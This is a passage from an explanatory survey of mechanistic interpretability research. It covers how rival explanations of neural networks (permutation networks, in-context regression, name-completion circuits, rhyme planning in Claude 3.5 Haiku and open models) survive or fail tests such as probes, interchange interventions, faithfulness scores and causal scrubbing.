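The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent across the 100 networks, but it was close to 100 per cent for about half of them (at least 95 per cent for 45) and zero for most of the rest.

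The failures led Wu and colleagues to notice differences among the networks. In some networks, *p* was not the same for all neurons. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. Other networks lacked neurons for some pairs of arrows. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, like those Yip and colleagues studied. In Yip and colleagues' networks, each neuron supplies one narrow rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve, so a limited number of neurons can stand in for a continuous range of angles.

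All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons that matched both earlier descriptions, including the networks they could not explain, so checking more neurons for cosets or representations would not have revealed the problem.

The guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against the coset hypothesis than it looks. The hypothesis specifies which permutations share a weight but leaves many of the values open, so the program had to assume the worst about them. The hypothesis also leaves out the constant that the network adds to each answer's score. Wu and colleagues trained networks without these constants to test the hypothesis more fairly, but the guarantee was still zero. They acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. A different program based on the same hypothesis might do better, so this result does not show that the observations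 about cosets are wrong.

### What later work added

Later research on training explained part of the structure in the formula. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that in a simplified version of the network, each neuron almost always comes to use a single irreducible representation, along with its mirror image if the representation has complex numbers. Each neuron also uses the matrices only through particular pairs of arrows, and its output weights are tied to its input weights much as Wu and colleagues had found. The proof assumes that neurons square their inputs and that training includes every pair. It does not show that the arrows form a small set that the group permutes.

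In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved that two-layer networks whose weights all start close to zero learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded.

It is less clear why a network learns one representation rather than another. In He and colleagues' experiments, networks learned representations with larger matrices more often, because more of the random starting weights fell in their directions. But the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on five objects never learned the representation with the largest matrices, which are 6 by 6. The number of arrows fits those results better, though the two sets of experiments used different groups and activation functions.

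*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extended the earlier explanations to multiplication modulo a number that is not prime. The numbers do not form a group under this operation because some have no inverse. Modulo 6, 2 × 3 and 2 × 0 are both 0, so nothing can undo multiplication by 2. When no prime divides the modulus more than once, the numbers fall into classes in which each number has an inverse, and the network's scores follow the group pattern inside each class.

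In December 2026, Jeong, Kim and Hwang published *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, which studied permutations of five objects again. They used only the multiplication table to calculate in advance which directions the input vectors would need. The smallest sufficient sets have 16 dimensions, and each comes from one of the two representations with 4 by 4 matrices. Unrestricted networks took a median of 64,050 training steps to reach 95 per cent accuracy on new pairs, while networks restricted to these directions from the start took 150. Networks given only the sign of each permutation could not exceed an accuracy of one in 60, because 60 permutations share each sign.

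These results show how much the choice of representation matters for learning the task, but not how the neurons use it. Neurons like the one in the coset example, with values that average zero, have weights in the same 16 dimensions as the standard matrices, so restricting a network to those dimensions would not rule out the matrix hypothesis, the coset hypothesis or the new formula.

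## Which common tests fail to separate rival explanations?

A test can separate two explanations of a network only if they predict different results. Stander and colleagues' interventions on permutation networks could not separate the coset hypothesis from its rivals, because the interventions had the same effects on networks to which the hypothesis could not apply. The field's standard tests all have versions of this weakness. An explanation can match a network's outputs, or do well on tests that use probes, swapped activations or faithfulness scores, and still be wrong.

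### Matching outputs: gradient descent or a faster method?

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning and often study it with linear regression. Each prompt contains example pairs in which the input is a list of numbers and the output is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights in the sum differ from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer them before it can predict the output for a new input.

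Gradient descent, a standard way to find such weights, starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Engineers train networks the same way, so it was a natural first hypothesis about what happens inside them. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed how to set up a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax function, so that it carries out exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. When they trained such a layer on regression, its error equalled that of one gradient descent step, and its weights matched the construction. They hypothesized that transformers in general learn from prompts by gradient descent, but expected their simplified networks to explain only part of the process.

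The evidence for deeper networks relied more on similar predictions, which are weak evidence because every method that solves the regression ends up with the same answer. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared how methods approach the answer. Its main rival to gradient descent was the iterative Newton's method, a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

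A single weight shows the difference in speed. Suppose one step of gradient descent leaves 99 per cent of the error, and Newton's method starts from a matching point. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 0.99, while each step of Newton's method squares the fraction that remains.

| Steps | Error left by gradient descent | Error left by Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
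| 5 | 95% | 72% |
| 8 | 92% | 8% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.003% |

Ten steps of Newton's method do the work of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, steps of gradient descent.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on problems with 20 weights and up to 40 examples. For each layer, they trained a new readout that turned the layer's activations into a prediction, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They looked for the number of steps after which each method's errors were most similar to the layer's.

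Between layers 3 and 9, each layer improved the prediction about as much as three steps of Newton's method. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Gradient descent is slower on data that varies much more in some directions than in others. When the variation differed by a factor of 100, the transformer still matched 21 steps of Newton's method, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps.

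This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in these networks, but it does not show what they do instead. Another fast method, BFGS, matched the layers in the same way, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer uses some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can carry out *k* steps of Newton's method in *k* + 8 layers. That construction would fit only four steps into 12 layers, so the trained network must work differently.

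In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with linear attention to fill in the missing block of a table of numbers, a task that includes regression as a special case. To find the method the transformers had learned, they simplified the trained weights step by step into a short update rule, which closely reproduced the activations at every layer. Each layer rescales the data so that the directions with the most variation shrink the most, then updates its prediction much as gradient descent would. The rule converges at second-order speed.

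Von Oswald and colleagues had already found the same rule in the regression case. They called it GD++ and described it as gradient descent with a curvature correction. So part of the dispute is over what to call a method that resembles both.

Work from 2026 has not settled whether other transformers learn gradient descent. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer trained to imitate plain gradient descent on a classification task learns a different rule, which rescales each step. In July, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) called the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". In November, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reported a small transformer that was as accurate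 as four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size. But the known construction for running gradient descent in a transformer needs a larger network for just two steps, so equal accuracy is not evidence that the small transformer carries out those four steps.

### When a probe does the work

Training can teach a powerful probe to memorize the right labels, or to compute a variable from other information in the activations.

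In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorize. To test a probe that predicts parts of speech, the researcher gives every word a fixed random label, so that "cat" might always be 3 and "run" always 17. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which label belongs to which word. If a probe gets 97 per cent on parts of speech and 95 per cent on the random labels, its success is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. If it got 95 and 60 per cent instead, the evidence would be stronger.

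Other researchers proposed measuring a probe's complexity alongside its accuracy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field never settled how to balance the two. Limiting a probe's capacity also cannot remove every problem, because a probe with only two hidden neurons can work out whether an Othello disc is black from whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is.

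Another check is to run the whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number that would seem to respond by chance.

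The paper's equivalent for networks is a statistical test. Researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones many times, apply the same method to each copy, and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p-value means that random weights would rarely produce such a good result. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

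One experiment trained linear probes on BERT's activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but a test comparing them with probes on 100 random versions of BERT could not distinguish the two at any layer. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish them only at BERT's middle layers.

A third experiment tested whether the small language model Pythia-160m represents where places are. The researchers kept the model's table of input vectors and randomized everything after it. A linear probe explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the places' coordinates from the input vectors, and about 38 per cent from the output of the last random layer. The probe did significantly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, so training improved the result, but by much less than a comparison with guessing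 would suggest.

BERT may still have information about sentiment despite these results. A review containing "terrible" is probably negative, and traces of the word remain even after it passes through random layers. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add to the information already in the input.

### Swapping a direction the network does not use

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that interchange tests can also mislead when researchers can search for the best direction to swap. The swap may create an effect that plays no part in the network's normal operation.

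A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the residual stream has a coordinate *u* that is +1 for one type of input and −1 for the other, but no later component reads it. Later components read a second coordinate, *v*, and a nonzero value of *v* would change the answer. But *v* is zero for every normal input, so this path is dormant and the network computes its answer another way. A researcher runs the network on an input with *u* = −1 and swaps in part of the activation from an input with *u* = +1.

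| Direction swapped | *u* afterwards | *v* afterwards | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | +1 | 0 | No |
| *v* | −1 | 0 | No |
| Diagonal halfway between *u* and *v* | 0 | +1 | Yes |

The two inputs have different positions along the diagonal because *u* differs. Swapping the first position for the second raises both *u* and *v* by 1, which activates the dormant path. The reverse swap sets *v* to −1 and can change the answer the other way. A search for the direction with the best interchange accuracy would therefore pick the diagonal, although *v* normally carries no information and nothing downstream uses *u*.

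Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a reply in 2024. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop interchange tests, co-authored both the reply and the paper it answered. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), the reply argued, among other things, that explanations found in this way still let researchers predict and manipulate the network's behaviour.

That would be true of the diagonal, which reliably changes the answer even though the network does not normally use it to get its answer. The reply defends the direction as a means of control, while Makelov and colleagues were asking whether it describes the mechanism. Testing *u* and *v* separately would expose the problem in this example, but a direction in a real network combines hundreds of coordinates or more, and the researcher first has to work out which parts of it do not affect later layers.

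### How analysis choices change a faithfulness score

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what replaces the activations outside it. Suppose a circuit adds 3 points to the margin in favour of the right name, and one head outside the circuit adds 2, so the whole model has a margin of 5. The table shows three ways to replace that head's output.

| Replacement | Head's contribution | Margin | Share of the model's margin |
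|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 60% |
| Its average over similar sentences | 0.5 | 3.5 | 70% |
| Its output with the two names exchanged | −2 | 1 | 20% |

These choices are all reasonable, but they have different effects. Using an average keeps whatever the head does on every sentence, while exchanging the names adds evidence for the wrong answer. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that existing methods of measuring faithfulness are highly sensitive to such apparently minor changes. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

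Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, used the software from that study to analyze how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices together, including the method of finding the circuit, the replacement for removed activations, the measure of performance and the sample of sentences. Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to reduce each circuit to a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

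Two different combinations of the seven choices led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement, in 41 per cent of cases, was that the model relies on a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, in 28 per cent, was that it relies on a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4 per cent of their combined connections. The measure of performance was the most influential choice, but even when it was kept the same, the statements differed 59 per cent of the time.

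These figures overstate how much careful researchers would disagree. About a third of the circuits contained only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits of that size picked the right name only about half the time, so few researchers would offer one as an explanation. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only on whether they were in the early or late layers, the rate of disagreement fell to 27 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. That is still high for one small model. Backup heads may be part of the reason, because different sets of heads can copy the name.

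### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Most studies test only one or two explanations, so they don't show how many others would have passed the same tests. Méloux and colleagues used networks so small that they could check nearly all the candidate explanations. Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computed the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

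The first search went from the circuit to the algorithm. Of all possible circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, there were 536 ways to label a circuit's neurons with logical operations, such as "both inputs are 1", that were consistent with the neurons' activations. This gave 45,543 explanations in total.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate formulas for XOR. They tried every way of matching the formulas' intermediate variables to groups of neurons, and kept those with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 such matches, with at least one for each formula.

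Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had only one explanation when the search started from circuits, and fewer than 2 per cent did when it started from algorithms. Networks that had to compute several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

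Many of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. For one network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 ways to label a circuit. One of its neurons is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. If the cutoff between high and low activation falls between the two lower levels, the neuron computes "not both". If it falls between the two higher levels, the neuron computes "neither". Each label appears in half of the 24 explanations. But the neuron's activation roughly tracks how many inputs are 1, and the two labels compete only because the hypotheses are limited to yes-or-no variables.

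Other alternatives differ in substance because they place a variable in different neurons. In the same network, either of two neurons can represent "at least one input is 1" and pass the interchange test perfectly. The test therefore does not show where the network computes that variable, even though the researchers checked every pair of inputs.

### How a flexible map can fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues obtained a more general result by studying the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search normally uses a linear map that can only rotate or reflect the activation space, so each variable has to lie along certain directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues made five assumptions and asked what would happen if the map could be any reversible function, however complicated.

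1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network does the task correctly.

An interchange test replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The test needs a map between the activations and the algorithm's variables. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for the task provably has a map that passes every interchange test. A layer's activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can calculate the algorithm's variables from them, even if the network never does. After a swap, the map can set the activations to whatever values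 make the network give the algorithm's answer, so the map is doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

To test whether such maps exist in practice, the researchers trained non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was again to complete a sentence with the right name, and the proposed variable was whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With the non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model.

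The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but that map may not work on new inputs. The maps had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in training. In another task, a small network had to compare two pairs of inputs, and one proposed algorithm stored the first input before computing the answer. No map scored more than about 50 per cent for this algorithm, which the researchers attributed to the maps' limited capacity.

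### Which replies solve the problem?

The random-network test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would reject Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps, because they work just as well without a trained network. But the paper calls the test "a low bar", since two incompatible explanations of a trained network can both do better than chance.

Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant variables linearly. This addresses their result by preventing the map from carrying out the whole algorithm, but the test then assumes linearity and can no longer check it. The other ambiguities also remain. The diagonal that activates a dormant path is a linear direction, and Méloux and colleagues' explanations of the XOR network needed nothing more complicated than cut-offs on neurons' activations. Testing a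 map on new names, or on other inputs absent from its training, is a useful extra check because it doesn't assume a particular form of representation.

Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes. This can rule out needlessly complicated explanations, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example where it fails. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either component is 1. As with backup heads, a circuit with only one of the two components is perfectly faithful. The two possible circuits are equally simple, and both are simpler than the full description. The table shows what happens when the input is 0 and a researcher sets one of the components to 1.

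| Explanation | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Actual network** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

The simplest explanations are wrong here, and two further interventions reveal the right one. More interventions like these separate rival explanations directly, if researchers can find ones for which the explanations predict different results. Such interventions are easy to find with two components but much harder to find in a large network, where a second path may be active only for some inputs.

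The remaining reply is to judge explanations by their use. Méloux and colleagues point out that two formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions. If researchers only want to predict or control a network's behaviour, they may not need a unique explanation either. This changes the goal, because a useful explanation no longer has to describe the algorithm the network runs. Researchers would still need controls, because a method that seems useful may work just as well on a random network. They would also still have to choose between rival explanations to predict what a network will do on new kinds of input, because explanations that agree on every input tested so far may disagree on the next one.

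## Which practices exposed the mechanisms that first guesses missed?

In most of these cases, one identifiable step led researchers to replace the first hypothesis or add to it.

| Case | First hypothesis | Step that changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | The network stores black and white discs in a non-linear form | Finding a neuron that responded to opposite colours on alternate moves |
| Calendar questions | The model rotates around a circle of 12 months | Copying its activations into a plain sum, which gave 14 and not 2 |
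| Arithmetic in language models | The model uses column addition or a memorized table | Plotting single neurons' responses to every pair of numbers |
| Modular addition | Small transformers all add by rotation | Changing the attention and measuring where two methods should differ |
| Permutations | The network multiplies matrices | Listing each neuron's weights for all 120 permutations, then comparing neurons |
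| Completing a sentence with a name | Three heads write the name | Removing all three and tracing the output again |
| Regression from examples in a prompt | The network runs gradient descent | Comparing progress layer by layer |
| Continuing repeated text | Two attention heads pass on one simple signal | Replacing everything the hypothesis left out |
| Rhyming couplets | The model picks the rhyme when it gets there | Tracing the rhyme back to the end of the previous line |

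### Looking at neurons and symmetries before naming variables

Researchers have to name a variable before they can train a probe for it, but examining a neuron's strongest inputs may reveal a common feature that nobody expected. Nanda was not looking for "mine" and "theirs" when he found neuron 1393 in Othello-GPT.

Inspecting neurons is most reliable when researchers can check every possible input. They could do this for the permutation networks and for calculations with two numbers up to 300, about 90,000 pairs. Nobody can list every sentence, so for ordinary text researchers usually collect the inputs that activate a neuron most, which can suggest a simpler rule than the one the neuron follows. Even a complete record of each neuron's activity can miss how neurons work together. In the permutation networks, the relationships between neurons' weights were part of the explanation.

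A task's symmetries can also suggest better variables, as the interchangeable colours in Othello suggest "mine" and "theirs". Looking for symmetries takes almost no effort because it requires only the rules of the task, but a network may not use a symmetry that the task has. For example, six months after August is February, and six months after September is March. This regularity suggests a circle with 12 positions, which would have been the wrong hypothesis for how Llama answers calendar questions.

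### Replacing everything a hypothesis calls irrelevant

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, introduced a more systematic test. It starts from the idea that a hypothesis about what matters in a network also implies what doesn't. If a component only checks whether a number is greater than 3, its output for 5 should be interchangeable with its output for 8. The method makes all such exchanges at the same time, wherever the hypothesis permits them, then measures how well the network still performs.

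Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second and D combines the results, while component C and the third number are irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test has four steps.

1. For A, pick a random input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4), and use A's activation from that input.
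2. For B, separately pick an input whose second number is greater than 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. For C, pick any input at all, such as (2, 1, 0).
4. Pass these activations to D and compare the output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

In a deeper network, researchers apply the same rule to whatever feeds A and B, working back to the input. They use activations from real inputs because zeros or averages could put the network in an unnatural state. Unlike an interchange test, causal scrubbing checks whether the network still performs well after every change that should not matter if the hypothesis is right.

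Redwood Research first applied the method to a three-layer transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and each closing bracket comes after the opening one it matches. The researchers had already concluded that two heads check the numbers and a third checks the order. On their scale, the intact network scores 100 per cent, and it scores 0 when its answers are shuffled among the inputs.

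| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the numbers of brackets, a third checks the order | 88% |
| The first two heads also check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket | 93% |
| Adds how the first two heads get their information | 88% |
| Adds how the third head gets its information instead | 84% |
| Adds both | 72% |

The second version corrected a mistake in the first. The later versions scored lower because they made more specific claims, which permit more replacements. The test of the most detailed version combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The third head pushes the answer toward "unbalanced" if any position fails its check, so one imperfect replacement among 40 positions can change the answer.

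The percentages are hard to interpret. A score of 72 per cent looks respectable because a score of zero corresponds to a loss of 4.30, but it still represents a loss of 1.22. Since 26 per cent of the sequences were balanced, giving every sequence a 26 per cent probability of being balanced would produce a loss of 0.57. The altered network judged 82 per cent of sequences correctly, but its loss was higher than this because it was very confident even when wrong.

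The second test concerned induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. Suppose a model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token. In the simple explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it. The induction head, in the second layer, attends to a token marked "urs" and copies it.

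A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested this explanation on a two-layer model without MLPs. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on other texts raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores measure how much of this 0.053 difference each hypothesis recovered.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Simple explanation | 35% |
| Adds the first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
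| Compares the last three tokens, not just one | 76% |
| Lets four first-layer heads work normally | 91% |
| Makes a more specific claim about three of those heads | 86% |

The researchers preferred the last version to the one that scored 91 per cent, because leaving four heads alone explains little about them. They also tested the three parts of the simple explanation separately, which scored 51, 79 and 90 per cent. Anyone who had tested only the best part would have thought the explanation nearly complete. Some of the researchers who originally described induction heads guessed the combined score roughly right, so they probably regarded the simple explanation as a rough outline.

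A wrong hypothesis can get a high score. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, swapping inputs that agree on one will usually preserve the other, so the test does not show which one the network uses. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out components that work against the right answer, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever that would change the result most, to expose what the hypothesis omits.

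Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later suggested that this was partly because it is awkward to program and makes explanations look bad. Explanations' low scores also helped convince the team to give up interpretability research. A few months after publication, one author admitted not knowing what the percentages meant, and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that fool the network. But when one researcher applied causal scrubbing to the account of modular addition, the account held up well.

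### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds a rhyme

Researchers need at least two explicit hypotheses to design an experiment like the one that decided the calendar case, and the result may not rule out a third hypothesis that nobody has thought of.

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise when it wrote rhyming couplets. This was a natural guess because the model was trained to predict one token at a time. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If it was improvising, it wrote most of the line first and then chose a last word that rhymed and made sense. The other hypothesis was that it chose the rhyme first and wrote a line that led to it.

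The researchers replaced the model's neurons with the same substitute they had used to study addition. For each prompt, they kept the real model's attention patterns fixed and added a correction for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. They could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones. Starting from "rabbit", they followed the largest contributions backwards.

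An important part of the path to "rabbit" ran through the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. At that token, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later raised the score of "rabbit". If the model had improvised, features for rhyme and features for meaning should have combined at the end of the second line instead.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested this path in the real model.

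- **Position:** They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", taken from another poem, at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline.
- **Earlier words:** The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed them, the model chose different words in the middle of the line, which led to "habit".
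- **Other poems:** They added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the added word in 70 per cent of cases.

The changes to earlier words are the best evidence of planning, because a model that chose its rhyme only at the end would not need to adapt the words before it. The 70 per cent success rate shows that researchers can impose a rhyme, but not how often the model plans one on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their substitute model may have lacked the right features for the other poems, or the original model may sometimes improvise.

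### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Outsiders cannot repeat the whole experiment, because neither Claude 3.5 Haiku nor the substitute is public. Researchers have instead looked for the same mechanism in open models, with mixed results.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used a semi-automated test on Gemma-2-2B and found no evidence of planning in the carrot couplet. Suppressing the "habit" features did not change the earlier words, although it had in Claude.

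*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether models use the rhyme information they store at the newline in a couplet. In the largest model from each of three families, probes read the coming rhyme much better at the newline than at the first token of the next line. Ma and Rui then replaced the newline activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the new lines took the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, although replacing the activation at the last word of the first line worked well. These two models therefore seem to take the rhyme from that word, even though a probe can read it at the newline.

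In Gemma, five attention heads carry information about the rhyme to the newline. Replacing any one of them had no measurable effect, but replacing all five together produced about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole activation. These results come from only five pairs of prompts, so they are rough.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried the suppress-and-add experiment on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, the edit worked at the end of the prompt but not at the newline. When Jacopin applied the edit at the newline and let the model write the whole line, the added word became its first word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Replacing the entire activation at the newline changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

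Jacopin does not regard this as a refutation, because these models are much smaller than Claude and the two studies looked for features differently. Lindsey and colleagues traced features back from a particular rhyme, while Jacopin looked for features that directly promote rhyming words and could have missed a plan stored in another form. Jacopin also notes that the original study gives no figure for how strongly it amplified features. In the smaller models, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25.

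In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between activations for lines with two different rhymes, and added it at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

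Changing the activation at the first line's last word would change the rhyme even if the model hadn't planned it, since the model would still use that word when choosing the rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore checked whether the earlier words in the second line had changed too. They deleted the first line and the rhyming word, then had the models complete what remained. The models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words led towards it. For example, one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but after the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

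In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found less planning in five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models often identified a rhyme early, but rarely chose earlier words to fit it. The largest model did plan over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" helped it choose "an" instead of "a". The results may differ partly because Hanna and Ameisen looked for features of particular planned words, while Maar and colleagues steered models towards a whole group of rhymes.

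The hypothesis that a model improvises its rhymes was wrong for the carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it may be roughly right for some smaller models. The claim that language models plan their rhymes at the newline would also be true of only some networks.

### Testing methods on networks with known algorithms

In all these cases, researchers had to judge an explanation without knowing the right answer. They can avoid this problem by building a network that runs an algorithm they have chosen. Tracr, a tool released in 2023, turns a short program written in the language RASP into the weights of a transformer. Sun and Toneva also used RASP to write their six methods for checking a list.

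Such networks can be unrealistically tidy, so Rohan Gupta and colleagues trained the networks in their 2024 benchmark, InterpBench, instead of setting the weights directly. The training rewards a network when swapping its activations has the effect that a chosen algorithm predicts, and prevents parts outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. The trained networks have known circuits but more natural weights.

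The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) followed in 2025. It mostly uses ordinary language models, but includes one network from InterpBench whose correct circuit is known. One part scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for locating a given variable. Distributed alignment search did best at locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

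*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits, some of which researchers had built into the networks. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour depends on the circuit, and whether every part of the circuit is necessary. The built-in circuits met these criteria, while circuits found in trained models met them to varying degrees. For two circuits, removing 20 per cent of their connections made little difference to how well they matched the model.

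These benchmarks test whether a method can find a circuit or variable that someone has already specified. In the Othello and calendar cases, the hard part was thinking of the right variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that interchange tests have the same problem, because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the real structure. A test closer to those cases would hide the algorithm and ask people to discover it. Stephen Casper set challenges of this kind in 2023, and two researchers used tests similar to causal scrubbing to confirm their solutions.

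AI agents can take the same kind of test. In 2023, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues gave language-model agents a set of functions designed to resemble parts of trained networks. The agents could try inputs, propose a description of each function and revise it after more experiments. Their descriptions often captured a function's overall behaviour but missed local details. Models have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Agents that can propose thousands of explanations will need stronger tests than people do, because more wrong explanations will pass a weak test by chance.

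### Thresholds, seeds and errors

Researchers can decide what would count as failure before they see the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* set four numerical thresholds in advance for its explanation of a small network that tracks nested brackets. One threshold limited how far the network's outputs could differ from those of an exact algorithm, and the actual difference was 1.74 times the limit. The match was still close enough that, without the threshold, it could easily have been called a success.

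The other three thresholds were no real test within a single network because the explanation could not fail to meet them. It was a rewritten copy of the network's own weights, so it was certain to match those weights and to predict the effects of changing components. When the study used one seed's network to predict these effects in another, it required a correlation above 0.99 but got between 0.52 and 0.69. This failure led to the idea that different seeds store the same features in rotated positions.

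In the rhyme study, Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they could not adjust a label to fit the result.

Training many networks from different seeds takes little compute for small tasks. It showed, for example, that the final formula for permutation networks fits only about half of them. Training many copies of a large language model is much harder, because each copy requires a full training run. More seeds also don't help if the same mistake applies to every network. For example, if all Othello networks track "mine" and "theirs", linear probes for black and white will fail on all of them.

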